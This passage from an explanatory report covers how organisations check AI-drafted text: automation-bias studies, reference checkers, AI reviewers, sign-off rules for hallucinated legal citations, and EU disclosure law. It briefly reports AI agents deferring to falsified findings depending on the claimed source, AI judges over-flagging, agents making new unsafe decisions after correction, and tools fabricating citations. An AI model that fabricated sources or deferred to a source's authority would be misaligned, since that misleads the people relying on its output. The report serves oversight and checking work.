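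The clearest experiments come from medicine, where researchers can plant a wrong answer and see who accepts it. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using AI suggestions, 12 of the 40 being deliberately wrong. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. Very experienced readers did much better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, even though they see such images all the time.

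Explaining AI advice doesn't necessarily protect people from its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it carried. So a draft from a trusted colleague needs checking as much as one from a chatbot.

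Chanda and colleagues studied errors their assistant made by itself. Each of 46 doctors answered 16 questions alone, saw the assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and then gave a final answer. Overall, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 of their initial answers but abandoned 23 that had been right.

In 48 cases, the assistant was wrong and the doctor was initially right. Doctors who thought no source supported the wrong answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source did support it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and because the doctors rated the sources themselves, the study can't show whether a convincing citation changed their minds or whether they found the citation convincing because they had already accepted the answer. A fabricated or misdescribed citation can make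 a wrong answer appear to have this kind of support.

Some studies report much lower rates of automation bias, partly because they divide by a different total. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI help, or about 7%, an expert gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one. But the 560 include cases in which the AI was right. When all decisions are counted in this way, the doctors in the Chanda study yielded to wrong advice in only 17 of 736, or 2%, although they yielded in 35% of the 48 cases in which they could have done so. An organisation that wants to know how good its checkers are needs the rate for cases in which they could have yielded. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make the pathologists yield more often, although their estimates got worse.

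Chen and colleagues cite a clinical deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations ended up in the final patient documentation.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's version reduces over-reliance, according to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*. A checker can do this by reading the source and writing down the figure it gives before looking at the draft. She can still benefit from the AI's help. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the technique does not remove the risk, as the doctors in the Chanda study had also committed themselves first and still gave up 15 of those 23 correct answers.

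Making verification quick also helps. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, and can increase it otherwise. A draft that gives the page and the relevant passage beside each claim is therefore safer to hand to a checker than one with only a bibliography at the end.

### Highlighting likely errors

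Renée Richardson Gosline of MIT and colleagues at the consulting firm Accenture tried to direct people's attention with colour. They first described the experiment in *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that the participants, 140 of Accenture's research staff, had 70 hours to produce two executive summaries from ChatGPT output.

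Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* describes how one group saw AI output marked in three colours, another saw two colours, and a third saw plain text. Orange marked statements that might be untrue, and purple marked terms that matched the prompt, internal databases or public information. Blue text below the output listed items from the prompt that the output had left out.

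People who saw plain text found 17% of the omissions, according to *With Generative AI, Overconfidence Is a Vice*, a reposted version of Gosline's article. The share rose to 54% with highlighting for errors and omissions only, and to 48% with all three colours. The two-colour version caused no significant delay, while people with all three colours took up to 61% longer. Haber reports the 54% and the 61% together, although they come from different groups, which makes the two-colour version look slower than it was. Also marking the text that is probably fine seems to have slowed people down without helping them find more omissions.

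The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Haber notes that the research was not peer reviewed and may reflect an industry perspective. Accenture supplied both the highlighting tool and the participants. Gosline later repeated in UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction* that well-placed friction "significantly improved accuracy" with little extra time.

The experiment also gave people more help than most checkers will get. Chakraborty describes the tool that highlights errors as hypothetical, and a real one would leave some errors unmarked. The blue list was easy to compile because it came from the prompt. If the analyst forgot to ask about patients without mobile phones, comparing the prompt with the output would not reveal the omission. Even with the missing items listed under the text, people failed to identify almost half of them.

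Participants in all three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Chakraborty takes this as a sign of overconfidence, but the question may have been too vague to pick up a difference. In either case, asking staff is a poor way to find out whether a checking tool helps them.

### Confirmation steps and routine clicks

Haber also proposes locking high-risk output until the user confirms they have checked it against reliable sources, much as a bank asks for extra authentication before a large transfer. He cites Gosline's study in support, but it tested coloured text rather than confirmations. He also accepts that people under time pressure bypass verification steps.

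Confirming claims can easily become a routine click. In a draft with ten wrong claims among 200, a checker could tick the boxes for the other 190 without reading anything and be right each time. Ticking a box takes a second, while checking the claim takes minutes, and nobody can tell from the finished form whether the checker did both. A single box for the whole document is worse, because it doesn't direct the checker to any particular claim.

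A better confirmation step would require something the checker can produce only by doing the check. For each claim in the top group, the checker could paste in the sentence from the source that supports it, and a program could then test whether that sentence appears in the source, as Chen and colleagues did with their hospital notes. For the 2023 trial, the checker would have no sentence to paste. This takes longer than a click, so it makes sense to require it only for the 40 most important claims, not all 200. The authority can also look at the timestamps, because someone who confirmed 40 claims in two minutes didn't open the sources.

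Pasting a sentence from the source proves only that the checker found the passage. She still has to judge whether, for example, a trial of students applies to pensioners.

### What a reference checker can establish

A reference checker is a program that looks up citations. It splits each reference into authors, title, year and journal, searches one or more databases, and compares the closest record with the reference. If no record is close enough, it flags the reference. It checks only whether the source exists.

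Such a program may flag a genuine report that no database has indexed, or an old book whose title the author misspelled. It may also pass a fabricated reference that closely resembles a real paper or that the database already contains. Requiring a closer match catches more fabrications but raises more false alarms.

Suppose the health authority's draft has 60 citations, of which 3 are fabricated, and the program is right 95% of the time about both real and fabricated ones. On average it would give these results:

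| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 2.85 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Real | 2.85 | 54.15 | 57 |
| Total | 5.7 | 54.3 | 60 |

The program raises about three true alarms and three false ones, so an alarm is as likely to be wrong as right. This surprises people who expect a 95% accurate checker to be right about 95% of its alarms. The reason is that there are nineteen times as many real citations as fabricated ones, so a small error rate among the real ones produces just as many alarms. If *b* is the share of citations that are fabricated, *s* the share of fabrications that the program catches, and *f* the share of real citations that it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are correct is

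*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If one of the 60 citations were fabricated, only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. If a publisher ran the same program over its whole output, and one reference in 24,000 were fabricated, as in Topaz's audit of biomedical papers, it would get about 1,200 false alarms for every correct one.

For a single draft, though, the program is well worth using. It reduces the number of citations someone must look up by hand from 60 to about six. A citation that it passes has about a 0.3% chance of being fabricated, down from 5% before the check. There is still a 14% chance that it misses at least one of the three fabricated citations, so the checker should look up the citations behind the most important claims whatever the program reports.

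A person has to examine each flagged reference before anyone deletes it. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid, and someone who has found three flagged sources in a row to be genuine may not bother to check the fourth. People may also trust the tool too much when it passes a reference. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* mentions a study in which incorrect computer prompts made image readers miss cancers they had spotted without help. A label such as "record found" is safer than "verified" because it leaves open whether the record supports the sentence.

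Buyers should ask for the two error rates separately. A program that passed every citation in this draft without checking any would be right on 57 of the 60, and its seller could truthfully call it 95% accurate.

### Using a second model as a reviewer

Another option is to have a second language model look for mistakes in the draft. Unlike a reference checker, it can compare a sentence with a source and comment on the reasoning. It works much better when it receives one claim and the text of the cited source, because it can then look for the relevant passage. With only the draft, it relies on what it learned in training and is weakest on the same obscure facts that the first model was likely to invent. The prompt should ask whether the source supports, contradicts or does not mention the claim, and request the exact words that justify the verdict, so that a person can confirm it in seconds.

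Models can share errors because they learn from much of the same text and are similarly rewarded for guessing. Churilov found, for example, that different models can invent the same software packages. A reviewing model that relies on memory might well approve a package name it would have made up itself. Two systems that search the same library will also miss the same documents. Using a reviewing model from a different company is a reasonable precaution, but giving it the sources probably matters more.

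Suppose a draft contains ten errors and each of two reviewers finds 80% of them. If their misses are unrelated, an average of 0.4 errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, two remain and the second reviewer has added nothing. Real pairs fall somewhere between, and an organisation can find out where only by testing both reviewers on drafts with known errors.

AI reviewers also raise false alarms. Haber notes that CriticGPT, a model built to catch other models' errors, itself produced hallucinations and false positives. Chen and colleagues had a language model judge other AI systems' decisions for potential harm and compared its ratings with those of physicians. The model rated 50% of the decisions potentially unsafe, while the physicians rated 23.5% that way. Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.21, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

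These figures imply that the model and the physicians agreed that about 17% of the decisions were unsafe. The physicians therefore confirmed only about a third of the decisions the model flagged, and the model missed more than a quarter of those the physicians considered unsafe. Severity is hard to judge, as the poor agreement among the human annotators shows, and the model was fairly small. A stronger model that only has to find a sentence in a source should do better. Still, an organisation shouldn't let an AI reviewer alone decide which errors are serious.

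An AI reviewer may also defer to authority. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* gave AI agents false findings attributed to different sources, and the agents' tendency to defer depended on the source. The study was a pilot with an imperfect comparison, but hiding the author's name and job title from the reviewer takes little effort.

### When several reviewers are worth only one

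Organisations often respond to the risk of error by adding reviewers. For example, if four colleagues all approve a draft in a shared document with the AI reviewer's comments already in the margin, their agreement may be very weak evidence that the draft is correct.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, analysed this problem mathematically for social media, where users judge whether a news story is true after seeing an AI's verdict and the judgements of earlier users. In their model each person also has a private impression, which is right with probability *q*. The AI is right with probability *α*. A perfectly rational person weighs each piece of evidence by the logarithm of its odds, so the AI's verdict is worth

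*k* = log(*α* / (1 − *α*)) / log(*q* / (1 − *q*))

private impressions. With people who are right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, *k* is about 1.6. The first person should therefore follow the AI even if her own impression points the other way. Her judgement then tells the second person nothing new, so he follows the AI as well, and so does everyone after him.

Nine such people will all give the same verdict, and it will be right 80% of the time. If they had judged separately without seeing the AI's output, a majority would have been right about 90% of the time. Each person behaved sensibly, but the group did worse than it could have because nobody recorded their own impression. When the AI is less accurate than the people, early users can still act on their own impressions, which can correct a wrong verdict but can also overturn a right one.

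Real people are less consistent. Lu and colleagues fitted the model to data from an earlier experiment in which participants judged news stories. On average, participants gave the AI less weight than their own impression but about as much as three to six other people's judgements. Most gave it too little weight, while a minority followed it at once. In simulations, relying too much on a weak AI did more damage than relying too little on a strong one, and showing different people different AI signals helped keep the crowd's judgements informative.

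The study did not test anyone checking a report. Its users have only an impression to judge by, whereas a reviewer can open the source. Doing so adds new evidence, however many people have already approved the sentence. The result applies best to reviewers who only read the draft and decide whether it looks right.

To keep reviewers independent, the authority can hide the AI's and other reviewers' comments until each reviewer has submitted a list of problems. Chen and colleagues did this with their own ratings. Three annotators scored every decision separately without seeing the AI judge's ratings, and the middle score counted. If the scores were far apart, a senior physician decided. Senior physicians also reviewed a random tenth of the other decisions to check whether the referral rule worked. Three reviewers for every sentence would be too expensive for most reports, but two for the 40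 most important claims may be affordable. At least one of them should work from the sources without any AI help.

### Repairing what the check finds

A checker who finds an error can correct the text herself, tell the AI tool to try again, or explain what is wrong. Chen and colleagues compared the last two options. They took 150 cases in which an AI system had made its first serious error and let the same system continue from that point under different conditions. In one, they told it only that its decision had not been accepted and that it should reconsider. In another, they gave it a structured correction stating the problem, the right action and the medical reason for it. Clinicians rated what the system did next without knowing which feedback it had received.

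| Outcome | Bare rejection | Structured correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error gone at the next decision | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Error gone and the next decision acceptable overall | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated unsafe decision within the next two | 19.7% | 30.2% |

A bare rejection, which doesn't identify what was wrong, fixed only a quarter of the errors. It could even do harm when a citation is fabricated, because a model given the prompt "That reference is wrong, try again" may invent another. The content of the correction mattered rather than its layout, as the same information in ordinary prose fixed 72.6% of the errors.

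The last row of the table is more worrying, because new unsafe decisions were more common after a full correction than after a bare rejection, although the size of the difference is uncertain (between 2 and 19 percentage points). The corrections themselves were rarely at fault. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept following corrections that new test results had made out of date. A report doesn't change from day to day as a patient does, so the 30.2% may not apply to documents. But a model that rewrites a paragraph to fix one sentence can easily alter the others, and a checker who rereads only the sentence she complained about will miss those changes.

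The experiment did not include correction by hand, which is often the better choice. A checker who can write a good structured correction already knows the right answer, so she could type it into the draft herself and leave the other sentences unchanged. For the 38% claim, she would delete the claim and its citation, then reread the recommendation, because it has lost its main support.

Returning the text to the AI makes more sense when the same fault runs through many paragraphs, such as last year's attendance figures used throughout. The checker should name the fault, supply the right figures with their source, and tell the model to change nothing else. A program that compares the two versions can then show every altered sentence, and the checker should treat each one as a new, unverified claim.

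## Deciding who signs off and what the signature asserts

Controlled adoption begins once the checkers have finished, when someone at the health authority has to decide whether the draft becomes the authority's report. Before the first draft arrives, the authority has to settle who approves, what the signature asserts, what proof of checking the approver must see, and when to send a draft back.

Courts offer the best-developed models, because signers answer for what they file and judges can punish them if it turns out to be false.

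### What the signature asserts

In early 2026 several of Florida's judicial circuits ordered people filing documents to disclose any use of AI and to certify that the contents were accurate. The Supreme Court of Florida, in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), called these orders reasonable but objected that they had created different duties in different circuits. On 28 May it replaced them with one statewide rule, effective 15 June. Anyone who signs a filing, with or without a lawyer, now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited".

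A Florida Supreme Court rule now bars the state's courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification duties by any means, though they may still warn people about AI and set rules for their own employees. The Eighteenth Judicial Circuit withdrew its AI order on 1 June in *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (2026). The supreme court had not consulted anyone before adopting the rule, so it took comments until 11 August. It does not appear to have revised the rule since.

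The rule already required signers to represent that they had read the document and that, to the best of their knowledge, there were good grounds for it. The new clause on authorities has no "best of my knowledge" qualification. A lawyer who sincerely believes an invented case is real has still made a false representation, although the judge may choose not to punish her. The judge must first give notice and a chance to respond, and can then impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

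This wording also covers a signer who doesn't know AI was involved, whereas a duty to disclose AI use only works if the filer knows about it. But signers don't have to write anything extra, so they can make the representation without thinking about it. The new clause also covers only legal authorities, not invented facts or missing precedents. "Accurately cited" could mean only that the name and page number are right, or also that the case supports the argument.

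Other American rules divide the duty differently. Black (2026) describes New York's rule in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, and *Commit or Abstain?* describes proposals in Texas and California.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What they must assert or do |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, rule 2.515 | Everyone who signs a filing | Represent that authorities exist and are accurately cited |
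| New York, Part 161 | Lawyers and parties who plan to use AI | Understand its limits; file accurate documents with no fictitious authority |
| Texas (proposed) | Everyone who signs a filing | Represent that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated |
| California State Bar (proposed) | Lawyers | Verify that authorities exist and are accurate |
| Federal Rule 11 | Lawyers and parties who sign or file | Certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that legal arguments and factual claims have proper support |

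California's proposal would require checking, while Florida's rule requires only a correct result. A Florida lawyer who checks nothing and happens to be right has therefore complied. An organisation should require both checking and a correct result, since it cannot rely on luck.

Rule 11 is broader than Florida's new clause because it covers facts, but the meaning of "reasonable inquiry" is open to dispute. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, finds that judges apply the rule inconsistently. Many have held that citing a fictitious case breaks it even if the lawyer did not know the case was fictitious, while some have declined to impose sanctions.

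The rule also has a safe harbour. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the filer 21 days to withdraw the document. A lawyer can therefore leave the checking to the other side and withdraw the document if that side finds an error. Rodriguez wants to remove this protection for hallucinated authorities and let courts compensate the people who had to deal with them.

If the health authority's director signs only "I approve this report", she says almost nothing about its accuracy. It would be more useful for her to state that named people opened the source for each of the 40 most important claims, that she has seen their record, and that nobody has changed the text since. She can't honestly say that all 200 claims are correct, but she can know whether these three things are true, and an auditor could check them later.

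### Who should sign

In Canada, the Alberta Court of Appeal held in *Reddy v. Saroya* that a Calgary lawyer "bears ultimate responsibility" for AI-hallucinated citations in a written argument, although an outside contractor had drafted it and the lawyer had banned AI tools at his firm (Wilbur, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*). The origin of invented citations also made no difference in the Spanish decision. A health authority that publishes a consultant's report under its own name should expect to be held responsible in the same way and should ask the consultant for the record of checks.

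Many signers have nobody to check their work. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analysed 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, up to October 2025, in which a lawyer's filing contained errors shown or suspected to come from AI. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices, another 39.5% had between 2 and 25 lawyers, and only two had more than a thousand.

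These shares do not prove that small firms are more careless because, as Pfefferkorn notes, small and solo practices dominate the American profession. They would account for most cases even if every lawyer were equally likely to make the mistake. Larger firms may also catch more errors before filing, or have more money to settle a problem quietly. But a solo lawyer writes, checks and approves the same brief, so no second person opens the sources. A small organisation in this position can swap documents with another, or pay someone by the hour to check the important claims.

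In a larger organisation, the approver should be someone who neither wrote nor checked the draft. They need to know the subject well enough to notice when a conclusion goes further than its source. They also need enough authority to refuse a draft even if that means missing a publication date, because approval from a junior manager who has never been able to refuse one is only a formality.

Judges face the same problem when they sign drafts written by their staff, as the Mississippi order with its invented ruling showed. Langham (2026) counts four instances in which judges were responsible for hallucinated material in 2025, and four more by late July 2026. Florida's new representation applies to people who file documents, and the supreme court left each court to govern its employees' use of AI. A court could ask clerks to make the same representation to the judge when they hand over a draft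 order.

### Proof that someone checked

Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, had strict rules on paper. In a letter of 18 April to a New York bankruptcy judge, the firm said that its lawyers get access to generative AI only after they complete two training modules, and that it tracks completion (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). The training teaches them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm's manual requires lawyers to check every citation and answer from an AI program independently. The firm also has a procedure for reviewing legal citations, whether or not AI produced them.

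On 9 April the firm filed an emergency motion on behalf of the liquidators of the Prince group of companies. The motion contained AI hallucinations because the people who prepared it did not follow the AI policy, and the citation review missed the errors. Lawyers at another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who signed the letter, learned of the problem a week after the filing, took responsibility and called the other firm to thank it.

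The letter lists corrections to 21 paragraphs of the motion. One citation of a real case had the wrong volume, page and year. The letter also lists corrections to five other documents, including the titles of two reports on forced labour in scam compounds. The firm does not attribute the errors in those five documents to AI, so the citation review seems to have been weak at catching ordinary mistakes as well.

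Training records and a manual show what staff ought to do. They can't show that anyone opened the sources cited in a particular motion, so an approver should ask for evidence about the document she is signing. The director of the health authority could require:

- the 40 most important claims, each with the supporting sentence from its source, the checker's name and the time of the check
- the list of topics the report ought to cover, dated before the draft
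- every alarm from the reference checker, and what the person who looked into it found
- a comparison showing any text that changed after the check

She can read this in half an hour. If anything is missing, she sends the draft back, even if she sees nothing wrong with it. When the deadline is too close for a full check, she can remove the unverified claims and publish the rest.

### What the approver can learn from a sample

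A record of checks may itself be wrong, and the director can test it by picking some claims at random and opening their sources. Suppose the checkers have missed all ten of the report's errors. For a draft with *N* claims, of which *D* are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* claims contains none of the errors is

C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 200 claims, 10 errors and a sample of 20, this comes to 34%, so she has a 66% chance of finding at least one. A sample of 50 raises the chance to 95%. Those figures assume that she recognises every error she meets. The table adds a less careful approver, whose catch rate (the share of the errors in front of her that she finds) is 80%, and a better draft with only two errors.

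| Claims sampled | 10 errors, perfect checks | 10 errors, 80% catch rate | 2 errors, perfect checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 34% | 10% |
| 20 | 66% | 57% | 19% |
| 50 | 95% | 90% | 44% |

A clean sample of 50 therefore lets the director say with 95% confidence that the report contains at most ten errors. It doesn't show that there are none, and if there were only two, she would probably miss both.

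Sampling can help the director decide whether a draft is good enough, but it is a very poor way to correct one. On average, a sample of 20 contains one of the ten errors, so if she corrects that one and signs, the other nine go out under her name. An error in the sample should instead send the whole draft back for another check.

The authority may want to excuse trivial slips, since otherwise a draft with two wrong dates would fail almost half the time on a sample of 50 claims. It should decide in advance which ones to excuse. A fabricated citation should never be excused, because it means nobody opened that source. If the record shows that the source was checked, the other entries in the record are suspect too.

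The director should draw the sample of claims with a random number generator after the draft arrives, because a checker who knows the selection beforehand can prepare for it. Checking 50 claims at six minutes each takes five hours, which is more than most directors can spare, so someone outside the drafting team can do the checking and report to her directly.

### When drafts arrive faster than people can read them

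AI speeds up drafting more than it speeds up approval. The best evidence comes from software, where colleagues normally review a programmer's proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their merged changes within a year.

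The company roughly reached its target after ten months. By then the number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load had about doubled. The company coped mainly by automating reviews.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
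| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved twice as many as before without commenting. This suggests that most of the additional load went into the kind of approval that takes the least effort. It doesn't prove that reviewers stopped paying attention, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment.

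He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These crude measures miss security holes, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. The changes the company labelled as AI-written may also have been safer than those it missed. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so others may see different results.

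A wider survey of code suggests that the decline in human review is uneven. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, a rate that held steady after coding agents arrived. The median gap in review rate between those changes and AI-assisted ones was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for much of it. Among contributors the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

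A rule requiring senior approval works better if it depends on what a change can damage, such as payments or patient records, than if it covers all AI-assisted work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of changes carried the AI label by the end of the study. A blanket rule there would have covered nearly every change, and senior staff would soon have been approving them without checking them properly.

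Academic conferences have a similar weakness. Acceptance looks like an endorsement of the whole paper, but reviewers seldom look up the references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classifies 100 fabricated citations that got through peer review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. A conference or research archive could run a reference checker on every submission and have a person check each reference it flags. One confirmed fabrication would be enough to return the paper, for the same reason as in the director's sample.

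He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity alongside output. For the health authority, that means limiting how many reports it starts. If AI doubled an approver's load and she halved her sample from 20 claims to 10, her chance of noticing a draft with ten errors would drop from 66% to 41%. The monthly count of published reports would not show the change.

### What may pass without a person

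Some software firms have already removed the human approver. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Critics question the quality of code produced this way, and some argue that people should still make the final decision to merge, or at least review selected risks.

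He and colleagues advise companies to decide beforehand which changes may go through without human review and to track the code that people no longer see. A workable rule is to let an output pass automatically only if a machine can test everything that matters about it and the organisation can undo it before anyone suffers harm. A reformatted table qualifies when a program confirms that every number is unchanged. So does a small code change that passes thorough tests and runs first on a system without real users.

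A package name suggested by an AI tool could pass if the program accepts only packages on an approved list, but the package's existence alone is not enough. Someone still needs to read the cited source even when a citation matches a database record.

By the same test, a person should stay in charge of decisions about individuals. Suppose the authority's AI reads referral letters and passes "low urgency" to the booking system. No program can establish that the label is right, and the patient may have waited months by the time anyone discovers a mistake. A clinician should therefore approve the label before the booking system acts on it. The AI could more safely move a patient up the queue for a clinician to look at. A wrong label would then mostly waste staff time, provided that enough appointments remain for everybody else.

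### Do certification and sanctions work?

No published study appears to compare fabricated citations before and after a court introduced certification or heavier penalties. Most of the argument rests on case counts. Langham counted 11 instances in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 by late July 2026. Rodriguez concludes from the rising number of federal cases that current sanctions do not deter lawyers. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) also argues that the combination of disclosure orders, bans and fines has done little to stop fake citations.

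The conclusion that sanctions fail may be right, but the counts can't establish it. Many more lawyers began using AI over the same years, and judges became better at recognising its errors. The rise might have been steeper without sanctions. Charlotin's quarterly figures fell during 2026, which by the same reasoning would prove that sanctions had started to work, but he attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools.

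The penalties give some reason for doubt. Fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500 in the federal cases that Rodriguez collected, though the National Law Review reports that other courts have imposed fines of up to nearly $60,000. Suppose that checking a brief takes three hours of a lawyer's time, worth $900. A lawyer who cares only about money would check to avoid a $7,500 fine if the chance of being caught were above 12%, but would never check to avoid a $250 fine. Lawyers also fear public embarrassment and referral to a disciplinary body, which may matter more to them than the fine.

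Uneven punishment weakens the threat further. In Langham's figures, courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 instances (19%) in 2025 and 58 of 668 (9%) in 2026. Some of the newer cases may still end in a fine, and 61% of the 2026 total involve people without a lawyer, whom judges may treat more gently. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 Indiana federal ruling in which the judge found that earlier, lighter penalties had not been enough to deter lawyers.

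Five of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's collection appeared in more than one case, and one appeared in four cases within 30 days. Punishment seems not to have deterred them, though they may have written some of the later filings before they were first punished. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify that they understand AI's unreliability and then file a flawed brief anyway.

People may overstate how much they check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a survey in which 87% of researchers claimed they always verify AI-generated citations, while 42% copied reference entries into their papers without checking them. The two answers may partly concern different references, since not every copied entry comes from an AI tool. Still, if most people already believe they check everything, a form asking them to confirm it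 will not change much. In the same survey, 77% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

Courts have also begun to put pressure on opposing lawyers. The ABA Journal reports that in September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over fabricated citations but refused to award his opponents their legal fees, partly because they had not alerted the court to the fakes. This gives opposing lawyers a financial reason to check citations. A public report has no opponent, so the authority would have to create that incentive itself, for example by paying an outside reader for each confirmed error.

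Florida could provide the missing evidence. Before 15 June 2026, only some circuits required disclosure and certification, and since then one statewide rule has applied to all of them. Researchers could randomly sample filings from both kinds of circuit before the local orders, after them, and after the statewide rule, then look up every citation. Random selection matters because it would include filings that nobody challenged. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a lawyer was fined in August after a state appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in the lawyer's filings, but one case cannot show how many other lawyers began to check.

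Even a list of penalties is hard to assemble. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* notes that American courts have no central system for tracking AI-related sanctions and argues for mandatory reporting. An organisation has an easier task because it holds all its own documents. To test a new sign-off rule, it can have people check random claims from reports approved in the year before the rule and the year after, without knowing which year each report comes from.

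## Disclosing that AI was used

The director's signature shows readers who is responsible for a report, but not which parts an AI tool drafted. "Disclosure" can mean any of four ways of passing that information on. The analyst can tell a colleague which paragraphs came from a tool, a consultant can tell a client, an author can tell a publisher or regulator, and the health authority can label the published report.

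| Recipient | What the recipient can do with the information |
|---|---|
| Colleague checking the draft | Check those passages first and ask the analyst how they came about |
| Client | Ask for proof of checking, or refuse the work |
| Publisher or regulator | Order extra checks, and hold the author to the statement later |
| Public reader | Decide how far to trust the text, and perhaps look up a source |

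The colleague who checks the report can do the most with disclosure, because the text can still change. Suppose an AI tool drafted 60 of the report's 200 claims, those 60 contain eight of the ten errors, and the colleague has time to check 60 claims. If the analyst has marked the AI passages, the colleague can check those and come across all eight errors, whereas 60 claims picked at random would include three errors on average. The drawback is that the two errors in the passages people wrote get no attention, so the most important claims need a full check whoever drafted them.

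### Published text in the European Union

The law mostly covers text published for the public. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose if AI generated or manipulated it. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and national authorities can enforce it, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The Omnibus, a package of amendments passed in 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but not this one. The only extension it grants under Article 50 gives companies whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output.

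The European Commission (2026) interpreted the terms in guidelines dated 20 July. Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people can read it, free or for a fee. The rule does not cover internal documents, professional correspondence or a consultant's advice to a client. Matters of public interest include public health, public services, consumer safety and the investor information in a listed company's reports. Novels and most advertisements are excluded. The rule would clearly cover the report on missed appointments.

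Text is exempt from disclosure if it has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. (A separate exemption covers uses that the law authorises for fighting crime.) The Commission takes human review to mean that people who know the subject deliberately examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spelling check, an automated review, a policy on paper or a cursory approval is not enough. The exemption lapses if an AI tool changes the substance after sign-off. The public should also be able to find out easily who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

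An authority can therefore publish a report written entirely by AI without a label, as long as competent people have checked it. This encourages checking, which improves accuracy more than a label does. But the guidelines don't specify how many facts a reviewer must check, so an authority that relies on the exemption should keep its record of checks in case a regulator asks for it. The exemption also means that readers can't tell from a missing label whether a report contains no AI text or a great deal of it.

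When a label is required, readers must be able to notice it when they first see the text, so a line in the terms of use is not enough. The labelling requirement applies to text published on or after 2 August 2026, even if it was drafted earlier. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

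Organisations can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary code of practice. Its signatories commit to policies for human review before publication, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

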